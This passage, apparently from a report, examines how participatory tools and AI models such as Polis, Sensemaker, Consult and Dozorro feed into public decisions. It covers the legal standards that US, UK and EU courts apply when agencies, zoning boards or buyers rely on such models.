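Missing votes make this worse. Most Polis participants vote on only a small share of the statements, and in a public collection of Polis conversations the median share of possible votes cast was 15.5%. When Blair and colleagues removed votes from the French data to imitate Polis, the rankings at low voting rates tended to be the reverse of those from the full data. They propose measures that average over many ways of dividing the participants, and missing votes affected these much less. Results for presidential candidates may not apply to questions such as street repairs,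 and the researchers were promoting an alternative, but their result is a serious warning for any large conversation on Polis.

### What Bowling Green did with a million votes

Warren County, Kentucky, used Polis to ask people in and around Bowling Green what they wanted the area to become over the next 25 years. Between 14 February and 17 March 2025, nearly 8,000 residents posted 3,940 ideas and cast more than a million votes, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*. If everyone had voted on every idea, there would have been about 31 million votes, so the average participant voted on about 3% of the ideas, compared with 15.5% in other Polis conversations. Ranking the ideas by agreement across groups could therefore have been quite unreliable.

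Besides Polis, the county used Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, to turn the ideas into a report with 12 topics and 70 subtopics. According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, a language model identifies the topics, assigns each statement to one or more of them, and summarises the results. For each subtopic, it describes up to five themes, based on the text of all the statements. It then summarises areas of agreement and disagreement, using statements that the software selects by their vote counts, excluding any with fewer than 20 votes. The documented method does not require agreement from each opinion group, so the summary can lose the protection that Polis's formula gives to small groups.

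Jigsaw found that repeated runs of the tool put statements under the same topics about 90% of the time. If that rate held in Bowling Green, roughly 390 ideas would change topic on a second run. This test measures only consistency, so a tool that misfiled the same comment every time would get a perfect score. Jigsaw also used people and other models to check the summaries for invented content. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* adds that the tool saved 28 days of work on average and that 83% of residents surveyed expected the report to lead to a better plan. These are marketing figures, and neither measures whether the report represented residents' views accurately.

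In the Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, Doug Gorman, the county's elected head, said he was gratified by the consensus on some of the larger ideas. He gave the example of redeveloping the riverfront, which had "over 80% positive feedback". But if the people who live by the river cast less than a fifth of the votes, all of them could have been against it.

Eight groups of volunteers then combined the public's ideas with their own analysis, and consultants merged the groups' recommendations into nine priorities. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), presented to the county's governing body that April, lists the riverfront under quality of life, along with a larger convention centre and hotel, an indoor sports complex and a stronger place on Kentucky's Bourbon Trail. The plan gives no vote counts for these projects, and readers cannot tell from it which ones residents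 had asked for and which the volunteers had added. Volunteers can reasonably use their own judgement in a 25-year plan, but an official would have weak grounds for defending the convention centre as the choice of 8,000 residents.

The participants were also self-selected. For a national follow-up called We the People, the organisers instead recruited about 2,500 people to match the population in age, race, party and other characteristics, according to PBS's *What Could BG Be goes nationwide*. This makes the voters more representative but doesn't settle which aggregation rule to use.

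### Consult and the rare argument

Many official consultations collect written answers without any votes. The UK government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to sort these answers. The tool proposes themes for each question, officials can edit the themes, and a language model then matches each response to one or more of them.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test of Consult on a live consultation, which was about the Scottish Government's plans to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six expert reviewers divided up the responses and corrected the themes Consult had assigned, changing nothing in 60% of responses. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added themes, was 0.76 out of 1. For example, if Consult finds themes A and B in a response where the reviewer finds A, B and C, the score for that response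 is 0.8.

People disagree about themes too. In an earlier evaluation, two reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose exactly the same themes 62% of the time, so Consult came fairly close to human performance. But this comparison may overstate how well Consult did. The Scottish reviewers saw its answers before giving their own and took a median of 23 seconds per response, so they may have accepted some doubtful choices.

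The reviewers' corrections moved themes by only about one place in the ranking on average, an effect the evaluation describes as negligible. But for two of the six questions, one theme moved five places, and on another question the top two swapped. Consult had put theme A first, with 318 responses against 277 for B, while the corrections put B first, with 329 against 250, so an official looking for the public's main concern would have got a different answer.

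Rare arguments are a bigger worry. Consult used the label "Other", for points that fitted none of the themes, 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes, and others only marked negative responses. Reviewers also said later that Consult's longer list, from before it condensed the themes, already covered most of the missing points. Still, the tool was poor at detecting when its list was incomplete.

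Misreading one important comment barely lowers an F1 score. In a consultation with 5,000 responses, it lowers the average F1 by at most 0.0002. Suppose 900 residents ask the city to resurface a street, and one retired engineer writes that the water main beneath it is about to fail. The engineer's comment should change the decision, but a table of themes would record it as one response out of 901, if at all. Counting themes is a sensible way to find out what most people care about, but it can easily miss a fatal flaw that only one person has spotted. American agencies that make rules have a legal duty to answer significant comments, however few people make them.

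Sensemaker carries a similar risk. An idea posted on the last day may never reach 20 votes, and a theme found in only one comment is unlikely to be among the five for its subtopic.

The Scottish consultation was meant to inform a bill on cosmetic procedures. The UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* reports further tests of Consult on several other consultations. The government announced that Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reading every response, although they would still review the themes and check how the tool had sorted the responses. The Scottish reviewers also wanted to stop checking everything, but said they first needed more confidence in the tool.

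If officials stop reading every response, they should at least read the ones that Consult could not place, including those it labelled "No Reason Given". Consult used that label far more often than the reviewers did. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they were replacing "No Reason Given", so Consult had treated people who gave an unexpected reason as if they had given none.

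### One combined score or a result for each group

A city could avoid choosing a rule by giving officials each group's results separately. For street A, the planner would see a 4 from the walkers and a 1 from the wheelchair users instead of a 3.1 that describes nobody's experience. This is much more informative, but it leaves the planner free to decide which group matters. Street Review gives each street 24 group scores, and an official who has already picked a street can probably find a few that support the choice. A combined score limits that freedom if the city adopts the rule before anyone sees the results.

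For each of the top twelve recipients, the food charity's software shows the dispatcher both the combined Borda score and how each group ranked that recipient on average. The dispatcher makes the final choice, and nearly all the participants were glad of that. But the top twelve often included no group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see those as well. One employee said she might use the group rankings to choose between two similar organisations. A volunteer lost some trust in the charity when she learned that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, though she still thought the algorithm was fair. This was awkward for the charity, but she would not have learned of the disagreement from a combined score alone.

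For official decisions, the best arrangement is probably a combined score, calculated under a rule the council approved in advance, with each group's result and size beside it. Officials who depart from the ranking should explain why in writing. Staff should also check whether other reasonable rules give the same order and, if they don't, as with streets A and B, tell the council before it votes. Separate results can also point to options that the ranking doesn't show. If the wheelchair users gave street A a 1 because of a missing ramp, the city might be able to build the ramp and still afford to repair street B.

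## When a rulemaking agency may rely on a community's model

A US federal agency may use a model trained by residents as evidence for a rule. The residents' involvement gives the model's scores no extra legal weight. If someone sues over the rule, judges will consider whether the agency explained what the model shows and gave the public a fair chance to criticise it. These requirements come from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 and the court decisions that interpret it.

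### From a proposal to a lawsuit

The usual procedure, called notice and comment, has six steps:

1. Congress passes a statute that authorises the agency to make rules on a subject.
2. The agency gathers evidence and drafts a rule. A White House office reviews the draft if the rule is important enough.
3. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments from anyone. AGU's *Public Comment Toolkit* (2021), a guide for scientists, gives the typical window as 30 or 60 days.
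4. People send in what the APA calls "written data, views, or arguments", which can include a model.
5. The agency considers the comments and publishes a final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The APA asks for a "concise" statement, but courts expect answers to significant comments, so it can run to hundreds of pages.
6. Anyone the rule harms can challenge it in federal court.

Judges reviewing a rule normally look only at the administrative record, which is the set of documents the agency had when it made its decision. They don't hear new witnesses, and the agency cannot defend a weak rule with a study it finds later. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, distinguishes this record from the public docket in *Adoption of Recommendations*, so judges may see documents that the public could not read.

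### What judges check

The APA requires courts to set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case is Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983). The government had required automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars, then dropped the requirement because it expected carmakers to install belts that people could detach. The Supreme Court held that dropping it was arbitrary, in part because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must examine the relevant data and rationally connect the facts to its choice. Its rule is arbitrary if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

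An agency must also disclose the important studies and data behind a rule in time for people to comment on them. In Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus (1973), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had limited dust from new cement plants but gave manufacturers the details of its tests too late. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, which hears many challenges to federal rules, sent the standard back to the agency. In American Radio Relay League v. FCC (2008), the Federal Communications Commission relied on staff studies for a rule on internet service over power lines, which amateur radio operators feared would cause interference. The commission blacked out parts of the studies, and the same court held that it should have released those parts for comment.

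Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court and now a Supreme Court justice, wrote separately in the radio case that the text of the APA does not support this duty. *Good Cause for Goodness' Sake* complains more broadly that appeals courts have added procedures the APA does not contain. For now, an agency that hides a model it relied on will probably lose in court, but the Supreme Court could relax the requirement. Some statutes, including the Clean Air Act, have disclosure requirements of their own.

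### Computer models in court

Courts have reviewed agencies' computer models for decades. In Sierra Club v. Costle (1981), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld limits on pollution from coal plants that rested partly on a model of the electricity industry. The court called such models useful but imperfect and open to manipulation. It wanted agencies to disclose their assumptions and data, take comments and admit uncertainty. It also insisted that responsibility for policy stay "with the agency rather than the computer". A planner who attributes the choice of a street to "the residents' model" would fail that last requirement.

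A model can be imperfect, but it must have a rational relationship to what the agency uses it to show. EPA failed this test in Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA (1994) because it had applied a generic model of how pollutants spread through air to a chemical whose known behaviour did not match the model's assumptions. In Appalachian Power v. EPA (2001), the agency had forecast how much power plants would run in 2007, but plants in some states had already passed the forecast in 1998. The court told EPA to explain the mismatch and accepted its explanation in 2004. An agency may therefore still be able to rely on a model with a surprising error if it can explain the error.

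The disclosure rule covers a model's method as well as its data. In Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. FMCSA (2007), the trucking regulator used a model of how crash risk rises with hours at the wheel. The court struck down parts of the agency's rule on drivers' hours because the agency had not given the public a chance to comment on the model's method.

Judges defer most when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise, so an agency need not use the best model available. But because that deference rests on expertise, judges may not defer much to a transport agency that adopts ratings its own staff cannot explain.

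### Why comments are not votes

An agency may overrule 50,000 objectors if it has good reasons, but it may not ignore a single commenter who finds a serious mistake. In NRDC v. EPA (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected the idea that commenters can win "by sheer weight of numbers". *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) notes that the APA does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The count may also be wrong. Until September 2026, according to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026), anyone could add up to 999,999 to the total displayed on the site by claiming to write for other people.

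The number of people who oppose a rule can still matter politically. Corcoran (2023) identifies four functions of notice and comment: accuracy, accountability and judicial review, democratic legitimacy, and "the right to be taken seriously". Widespread opposition bears on legitimacy, but a court reviewing the rule mostly considers accuracy and the agency's reasons.

A model that predicts residents' preferred street is much like an opinion poll. The agency can learn from it what some people want, but those preferences do not settle what the agency should do. If a model predicts where a wheelchair cannot get through, staff can check the prediction with a tape measure, and the agency can rely on it if it is correct.

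Opinions can also be facts in their own right when a statute makes people's experience relevant. For example, aviation regulators have long used surveys of how many residents find aircraft noise highly annoying. Residents' ratings of streets could serve the same purpose if enough people took part.

### One model, first as a comment and then as the basis for a rule

Suppose the Transportation Department proposes requiring sidewalks at least five feet wide on every street rebuilt with federal money. Wheelchair users in an American city have trained a model like Montréal's on their own ratings. They run it on photographs of 200 local streets that already meet the proposed standard, and it scores 80 of them below 2 out of 4 for accessibility. Many of those photographs show poles in the middle of the sidewalk. The group submits all this in a comment asking the department to require five feet of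 clear space instead.

The department doesn't have to accept the model, but it does have to respond to the point that a sidewalk can satisfy the rule and still be unusable, which is an "important aspect of the problem" under State Farm. It could reply that its definition of width already excludes obstructions, or it could send staff to measure some of the 80 streets. Replying only that the model had too few raters would be risky, because the photographs show the poles regardless of the model's quality.

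The department would not have to respond as fully to a vaguer comment. The court in Portland Cement also said that an agency's failure to answer a comment matters only if the comment is material. If the group had sent only a coloured map and a request for nicer streets, the department might not have needed to reply.

Now suppose the department uses the model to pick the number. Scores rise with width and pass 3 at about six feet, so the department proposes six feet for the whole country. This time the department has to defend the model itself, so it should publish the photographs, the rating instructions, the number of raters, the aggregation rule and the test results with the proposal.

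Opponents would then attack the link between the scores and the six-foot width. The ratings come from only one city, and the rule covers thousands. Wide sidewalks may be more common in well-kept districts, in which case the model may have learned to reward upkeep. If opponents produced a survey in which wheelchair users got stuck on streets with high scores, the department would have to explain the mismatch, as EPA did with its forecasts. It would also need evidence other than accessibility scores to justify the cost of the extra foot.

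The choice of score also matters because a model can bring in a factor that Congress did not authorise. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) raises this problem for AI in general and cites an Amazon model that showed gender bias. In Montréal, the model's inclusivity scores followed aesthetics more closely than accessibility. If the statute covered only access for disabled people, a rule based on those scores would be legally vulnerable.

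The department would probably lose if the model were its main support for the six-foot standard. It would have a much better chance if it used the model to choose streets to inspect, then based the standard on measurements and on tests of how much room wheelchairs need. The model would then only have to find likely problem streets, and an error would waste an inspector's time.

Timing could also cause trouble. If the department first saw the model in the group's comment and then based the final rule on it, opponents would have had no chance to criticise it. In Idaho Farm Bureau Federation v. Babbitt (1995), a federal appeals court held that the Fish and Wildlife Service should have taken comments on a late groundwater study before relying on it to list a snail as endangered. The department would be wise to reopen the comment period.

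A community group has one advantage over a commercial vendor in that it can choose to publish everything. An essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, argues that the standard federal rules for buying commercial products make it hard to compel disclosure of a model's training data and audit logs. It concludes that agencies generally cannot buy a model under these rules and still follow the APA when they use it in rulemaking. Residents who adapt a vendor's closed model would have the same problem.

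### Agencies that use AI themselves

Agencies also use AI to write rules and read comments. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) is a memo for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes AI in rulemaking. It reports that Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft, and that the goal was to send rules to the White House for review within 30 days. He said "We want good enough," according to *Government by AI?* (Streetsblog California, 2026), a reprint of the ProPublica article.

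The APA also allows imperfect rules, but the reasons for them must fit the evidence, and the department has fewer people to check those reasons. PYMNTS reports a net loss of nearly 4,000 of the department's 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since President Trump returned to office.

Other agencies use AI mainly on comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from a Bloomberg report, describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral towards a proposal. The Transportation Department also uses AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. This may help staff organise their work, but sentiment is close to a vote count, and courts care more about whether a commenter has found a mistake. The tool might label the wheelchair users' comment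 "supports" or "opposes", and staff would not learn about the poles from either label.

The public may not know when an agency has used such a tool. In July 2025, Student Defense, a legal group that represents students' interests, asked the Education Department for its contracts, policies, system descriptions and risk assessments concerning AI in rulemaking. According to the complaint in Student Defense's *National Student Legal Defense Network v. U.S. Department of Education* (2025), the department acknowledged the request but produced nothing, and the group sued that October. Student Defense's *Oversight of the use of AI in Federal Rulemaking* lists an earlier suit, filed in September, about comments on a rule for public-service loan forgiveness. Student Defense (2026) announced further suits in June, one over two unanswered requests about AI in rulemaking.

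These disputes concern access to records, so they will not decide whether the department may use AI to answer comments, and the complaint does not prove that it did. Federal judges struck down a loan-forgiveness rule on 30 June 2026, but according to Law360's *Trump Public Loan Forgiveness Rule Is Unlawful, Judges Find*, they did so because its limits on qualifying employers exceeded the department's authority. That would be a reason to strike it down however the department had read the comments.

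Supporters of AI in rulemaking point to the volume of comments. Marcum and Paine found an average of about 46,000 published comments a year on rules between 2000 and 2007, and 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025. The IBM Center for The Business of Government says handling the more than 1.1 million comments in a 2020 environmental rulemaking would be nearly insurmountable without technology. That somewhat overstates the difficulty, because a large agency could read them all without software if it had the staff. At 23 seconds each, the median time Scottish reviewers spent checking Consult's sorting, 1.1 million comments would take about 7,000 hours, or three and a half years of one person's work. Reading them without software would take longer.

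In How Regulators Can Use AI (2025), John Nay and Troy Paredes argue more broadly, in Skerry's summary, that AI could make regulators more effective and efficient, and help them weigh costs and benefits by comparing more variables and assumptions than people can. This is persuasive for calculations that staff could not otherwise do, but less so for deciding whose costs should count most, because more computing power does not resolve that question.

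The opposing case appeared in a series of essays on Notice & Comment in February 2026. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, warn that language models invent facts, agree with users who are wrong and struggle with long documents, so rules written with them are especially open to challenge. They also argue that the APA can plausibly be read to require substantive human involvement, which would stop agencies from handing over the work entirely. Better models will weaken the warning about errors but not the argument about human involvement.

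In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida explains why officials' involvement is hard to verify. The APA treats written work as a sign that officials have thought about an issue. That made sense when a careful reply to a comment took someone hours, but a language model can now write one in seconds, whether or not any official has read the comment.

The Regulatory Review partly answers this by arguing that officials' minds are opaque too, and that an agency can always invent a lawful reason for a decision it made on improper grounds. Courts deal with this by judging the agency's written reasons. If Aida is right, though, this solution is becoming less effective, because plausible written reasons now take almost no effort to produce.

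An older case, Morgan v. United States (1936), suggests a compromise. The Supreme Court held that whoever decides must consider the evidence, but that subordinates may sift and analyse it first. An agency could reasonably argue that sorting comments by topic is work that subordinates may do, and so may be done with software. That argument would be much harder to make if software wrote both the decision and the replies and an official only signed them.

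Official guidance is not expected soon. Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) describes a new ACUS project on how agencies receive, analyse and answer comments, including with AI. ACUS asked for public input in October 2026, and its members are due to consider the project at a meeting in December 2027 or June 2028. ACUS recommendations do not bind agencies, although many have led to reforms.

### The stricter test proposed for trials

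In trials, evidence rules keep some material from the jury. Draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. Rulemaking has no comparable screening, so the wheelchair users can put their model before the department by uploading it, even though a judge applying Rule 707 might exclude it for having too few raters.

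On the other hand, opposing lawyers at a trial can question an expert who presents a model, whereas critics of a proposed rule can usually only submit written comments. The lawyers would lose that advantage if machine evidence were presented without an expert. LCJ, a group that campaigns on litigation rules, presses this point in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, written for an October 2026 symposium on whether the courts need Rule 707 and a companion draft, Rule 901(c). The courts may get neither rule, as Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported by early November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" their AI rules project.

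### Conscientious consideration in the UK

British courts apply a shorter set of requirements, the Gunning principles, which come from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. Officials must consult while their proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough information for an intelligent response, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the responses into account. The UK Supreme Court endorsed the principles in R (Moseley) v Haringey (2014). They apply to local councils as well as ministers, so they cover local decisions about streets and schools, whereas the APA covers only federal agencies.

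Ministers can conscientiously consider consultation responses without reading every one. In a 2005 case brought by the National Association of Health Stores, the Court of Appeal accepted that ministers can rely on officials' summaries, provided the summaries include what the ministers need to know to make a proper decision. A summary by Consult could presumably meet that standard. But if it left out a warning from the one engineer who knew that a water main was about to fail, the minister would not have considered the most important response.

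The requirement to give enough information can cover the model itself. In R (Eisai) v NICE (2008), the drug company Eisai challenged NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund. NICE had used a spreadsheet model in restricting the use of an Alzheimer's drug, and had given Eisai a version it could read but not run. The Court of Appeal held that fairness required a working copy, so that Eisai could change the assumptions and see how the results changed. Residents who receive only a coloured map of their streets have less information than the read-only version gave Eisai.

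## When zoning boards and purchasing officials may rely on a community's model

The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to cities. A resident-trained street model is more likely to come up in a town's zoning decisions, which state law governs, or in its purchasing. In both, the evidence officials need depends on whether they are setting a policy for everyone or deciding against one owner or bidder.

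### A whole city and a single parcel

American judges rarely overturn a general zoning law. In Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty (1926), the Supreme Court held that a council's classification stands if its merits are "fairly debatable". Councils answer to voters, and a law that affects thousands of people gives many of them a reason to complain.

The owner of a single parcel has little of that political protection. In Fasano v. Board of County Commissioners (1973), homeowners sued after an Oregon county rezoned 32 acres nearby for a mobile home park. The state's supreme court held that deciding how one property may be used is closer to a judge's work than a legislator's. The people involved were therefore entitled to speak, present and rebut evidence, have impartial decision-makers, and get a record with adequate findings.

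Florida's supreme court took a similar approach in Board of County Commissioners of Brevard County v. Snyder (1993). The owners of a half-acre lot had asked to rezone it for multi-family housing. Residents objected, mainly because of traffic, and the county refused without giving reasons. The court held that an owner must first show that a proposal fits the county's comprehensive plan. The county must then show that keeping the existing zoning serves a legitimate public purpose, and "competent substantial evidence" must support its decision.

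Substantial evidence means roughly what a reasonable person would accept as enough to support a conclusion. This standard is not demanding, since a board can choose between two credible traffic studies and a court will normally accept its choice. But the evidence has to concern a fact that matters under the zoning law.

States disagree about which zoning decisions count as general lawmaking. California's supreme court held in Arnel Development v. Costa Mesa (1980) that rezoning is legislative no matter how small the parcel. Almost every state applies stricter rules to permits and variances, so relying on a community's model is hardest to justify in those decisions.

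### Why general dislike fails as evidence

An owner who meets the conditions in a permit law is normally entitled to the permit, and the neighbours' approval is usually not one of those conditions. In City of Apopka v. Orange County (1974), a Florida appeals court overturned the refusal of a permit for an airport because most of the opposition consisted of laypeople's opinions unsupported by facts. The court held that a large number of objections did not make up for the lack of facts.

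Residents can still supply good evidence. In Metropolitan Dade County v. Section 11 Property Corp. (1998), another Florida appeals court accepted residents' testimony on condition that it was based on facts. "This will ruin the neighbourhood" would not meet that condition. "The school bus stops where the driveway would come out, and I have seen two near misses this year" could, because the witness saw the events and needs no expertise to describe them. A prediction that traffic will double normally has to come from an expert.

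Relying on some dislikes can make an official decision unlawful. In City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center (1985), a Texas city had refused a permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities, partly because nearby property owners were hostile to it. The US Supreme Court held that negative attitudes and unsupported fears could not justify the refusal.

A model can hide this problem. If raters score streets with group homes poorly because they dislike the people who live there, the model may learn to give low scores to similar buildings. The board would then see a score of 1.9 instead of a hostile letter, though both would reflect the same prejudice.

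### An inclusivity score in a citywide plan

Suppose an American city has a model like Montréal's, and the council adopts a plan requiring wider sidewalks and ground-floor windows on new buildings in districts with low inclusivity scores. A property owner sues, pointing out that each demographic group had only two raters and that many photographs from the outlying districts were dark or blurred.

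The owner would probably lose. Many planners think that windows and wide sidewalks make streets more welcoming, so the policy is fairly debatable even if the model is poor. The courts therefore offer residents little protection from a bad model at this stage, so the council has to ask about the raters and the photographs itself, ideally before it votes.

The scores could also matter more in later rezoning decisions than when the council adopts the plan. Under Snyder, owners who want rezoning must show that their proposals are consistent with the comprehensive plan. If the plan labels a street "low inclusivity" and discourages any development that would reduce the score, the model's output becomes part of the test for individual parcels. A safer plan would name the physical problems to be fixed, such as missing kerb ramps, and leave the scores in an appendix that explains where staff looked.

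### The same score in a permit hearing

Suppose a developer applies to build a six-storey apartment block with parking on the ground floor. City staff run the architect's drawing through the model, which predicts that the street's inclusivity score will fall from 2.6 to 1.9, and the board refuses the permit on that basis.

The refusal would be open to legal challenge, first because "inclusivity" may be too vague to use as a permit condition. In Anderson v. City of Issaquah (1993), a town in Washington State had repeatedly told a developer to redesign a retail building. Its code called for "harmonious" buildings, and one commissioner had driven along the boulevard noting his impressions. A state appeals court held that the standards were too vague to enforce. An inclusivity score that combines safety, acceptance and cultural representation has the same defect, since an architect cannot tell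 from a score of 1.9 what to change.

The score is also weak evidence about this building. The Montréal model was trained and tested on photographs of existing streets, so its accuracy there does not carry over to architects' drawings. A predicted rating shows, at best, how a few people would react to a picture, not whether the building would keep anyone out.

The hearing could also be unfair. The developer needs the ratings and the method in time to rebut them, and may reasonably want to question someone about why the raters answered as they did. A board member who looks up the score after the hearing has used evidence that the developer had no chance to answer.

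The board might instead approve the building on condition that the developer gives up land for a wider sidewalk. Dolan v. City of Tigard (1994) requires the board to find, in each case, that the condition is related in nature and extent to the development's impact. If the street scored 1.9 before anyone proposed the building, the score cannot show that the building caused the problem.

The model could still help the city find evidence that the board could rely on. A low accessibility score might lead a planner to visit the site, measure the sidewalk, and find that the garage entrance would make it steeper than the code allows. A rater who uses a wheelchair might testify that this sidewalk is the only step-free route to a clinic. The board could base its decision on the measurement and the testimony without mentioning the score.

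### The limits that came with the Montréal maps

The limits proposed in the research behind the Montréal maps mostly match these legal ones. Mushkani allows street scores and maps to be used in planning, prioritising designs, and auditing inequalities between areas. Unless the city gives new authorisation, they may not be used for enforcement, eligibility, sanctions or decisions about individuals, or to justify surveillance. A council committee would approve any such change in scope, and use beyond the approved scope would be a reason to pause the system.

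Mushkani does not say whether "individual-level decisions" include decisions about property as well as people. A building permit seems to count, because it determines what one owner may do. Fining a shopkeeper because the model gives the shopfront a low score would clearly be ruled out.

Combined scores can support budgeting only where agreement is high and residents have negotiated a benchmark. Where people disagree, the city should show each group's results and record the disagreement. Agreement about inclusivity was low in Montréal, so a city that ranked streets for repair by a single inclusivity score would break this rule, even though repair planning is a permitted use.

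Stricter limits apply to pictures from the tuned image generator. A city may use them to develop ideas and prompt discussion if it labels them as synthetic, but it may not treat them as evidence of public support. A developer could not present a pleasing picture at a hearing as proof that residents had endorsed the design.

These are a researcher's proposals and don't bind a city that downloads the map. To make them binding, a council would have to put them in an ordinance or a contract.

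### When a community score can help to award a contract

Public buyers have to judge bids by the criteria they announced, and apply them equally to everyone. The American Bar Association's model procurement code, which many states have drawn on, bars buyers from using criteria that were not in the invitation to bid. EU law is similar. In Lianakis (2008), the Greek municipality of Alexandroupolis advertised a town-planning contract with three criteria, but its committee set their weights at 60%, 20% and 20% only after the bids arrived. The EU's Court of Justice held this unlawful because bidders need to know what counts when they prepare their offers.

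A city that scores bids with a residents' model without telling bidders in advance would therefore break the rules, however good the model is. It could announce the score as a criterion if the score concerns what it is buying. For a contract to supply benches, residents' ratings of how easy a bench is to use plausibly qualify, but their opinion of the manufacturer does not.

Bidders would also need a way to check the result. In EVN and Wienstrom (2003), the EU court accepted in principle that a buyer could give renewable electricity 45% of the marks, but only if the buyer could verify what bidders claimed. To use a model, the city would have to publish the questions, the weight and the aggregation rule, and freeze the model before bids arrive. It should also photograph every bench in the same place and light, so that a bidder couldn't raise its score by putting its bench in a sunny park.

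Even then, small errors could decide the contract. Suppose the city gives up to 15 points out of 100 for a predicted rating between 1 and 4:

points = 15 × (rating − 1) ÷ 3

A typical error of 0.2, plausible for the Montréal model on its own test photographs, changes a bid's score by one point. If two bids score 81.5 and 80.9, the model's error could easily have determined which one won.

With five bids, the city has little reason to use a model, because residents can sit on all five benches and rate them. A model is useful when there are too many items for people to judge, which is rarely the case in award decisions. The city still needs to announce rules for direct ratings and check that none of the raters works for a bidder.

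If the score concerns possible wrongdoing, it should only prompt an inquiry. Under EU procurement law, a buyer who receives a suspiciously low bid must ask the bidder to explain the price, and may reject the bid only if the evidence does not account for it. American courts also require a chance to reply. In Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense (1980), a federal appeals court held that officials violated due process when, doubting the integrity of a company that supplied milk to military bases, they denied it contracts without first telling it why. A company that lost a contract because a model flagged it as suspicious would have much the same complaint.

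### Dozorro and suspicious tenders

Ukraine has tried this kind of screening on a large scale. Its online procurement system, Prozorro, publishes data on public tenders, and the anti-corruption group Transparency International Ukraine runs a monitoring project called Dozorro. The State Audit Service, the official monitor, was already using 35 fixed risk indicators, such as missing documents. Dozorro's developers thought corrupt officials would learn to avoid triggering any published indicators, so they trained a model on experts' judgements instead.

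According to Transparency International Ukraine's *DOZORRO artificial intelligence to find violations in ProZorro* (2018), 20 experts received about 3,500 tenders and said whether each carried any risk. They did not see the amounts or the buyers' names, which should have reduced bias. Open Contracting Partnership's *How do you build a network of citizen corruption fighters?* (2020) instead describes volunteers from the monitoring groups swiping to choose the more suspicious of two tenders. The two accounts may concern different rounds of training. In both, the raters were procurement specialists, and there is no sign that the people who would use the school or road took part.

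The 2018 announcement does not give the share of flagged tenders that turned out to have violations, which an auditor needs to know. It has the heading "90% Accuracy" but never defines accuracy. If 5% of tenders are corrupt, a program that never flags anything is 95% accurate. The announcement reports that the model helped find 26% more tenders with an unjustified winner, 37% more with groundless disqualifications and 298% more with collusion. It does not give the starting numbers, so collusion cases could have risen from 10 to about 40 or from 100 to about 400.

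Activists checked the tenders that the model sent them, and the developers planned to retrain it on their findings. This plan makes sense, but it could entrench the model's mistakes. Resimić (2025), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, warns that a model trained only on detected cases becomes good at finding similar cases but worse at finding others. If activists rarely look at unflagged tenders, the retraining data will include few of the cases the model missed.

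Seeing a flag can also affect the person who checks it. *Explainable Detection of Anomalous Unit Prices in Public Procurement* (Babarytskyi, Bilova and Babarytskyi, 2026) tested a separate system on 16,103 food purchases in Prozorro. A language model labelled a sample of 400 and confirmed more of the system's flags when it could see them. Human reviewers may well do the same. Dozorro could guard against both problems by mixing randomly chosen, unflagged tenders into each batch without telling activists which ones they are.

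The hit rate in the food study also depends heavily on what counts as a hit. Of the 54 purchases confirmed as anomalous, 31 were data errors, such as a total entered as the price of one item, which are worth correcting but are not evidence of corruption. After a person corrected some of the language model's labels, Babarytskyi and colleagues could no longer show that the system had a significant advantage over a simple statistical rule, though it had seemed far better before the corrections.

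Officials did act on some of Dozorro's work. By 2020, monitoring groups had reported violations in 30,014 tenders and helped to fix 4,215 of them, or 14%. This figure covers all their monitoring, so it doesn't measure the model's hit rate. Some of the other 86% may also have been real violations, since officials can ignore a correct complaint. The State Audit Service adopted a similar risk-based approach, with every step recorded online, and Open Contracting Partnership reports that the service's reviews rose from fewer than 3,000 a year to almost 9,000 in 2019.

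Proof of serious wrongdoing was much rarer. Transparency International Ukraine's *DOZORRO 5 years* reports that more than 34,000 procurements were checked, 987 were cancelled and 271 contracts were terminated. The competition authority confirmed collusion in 56 cases, about one for every 600 procurements checked, and investigators opened 63 criminal proceedings.

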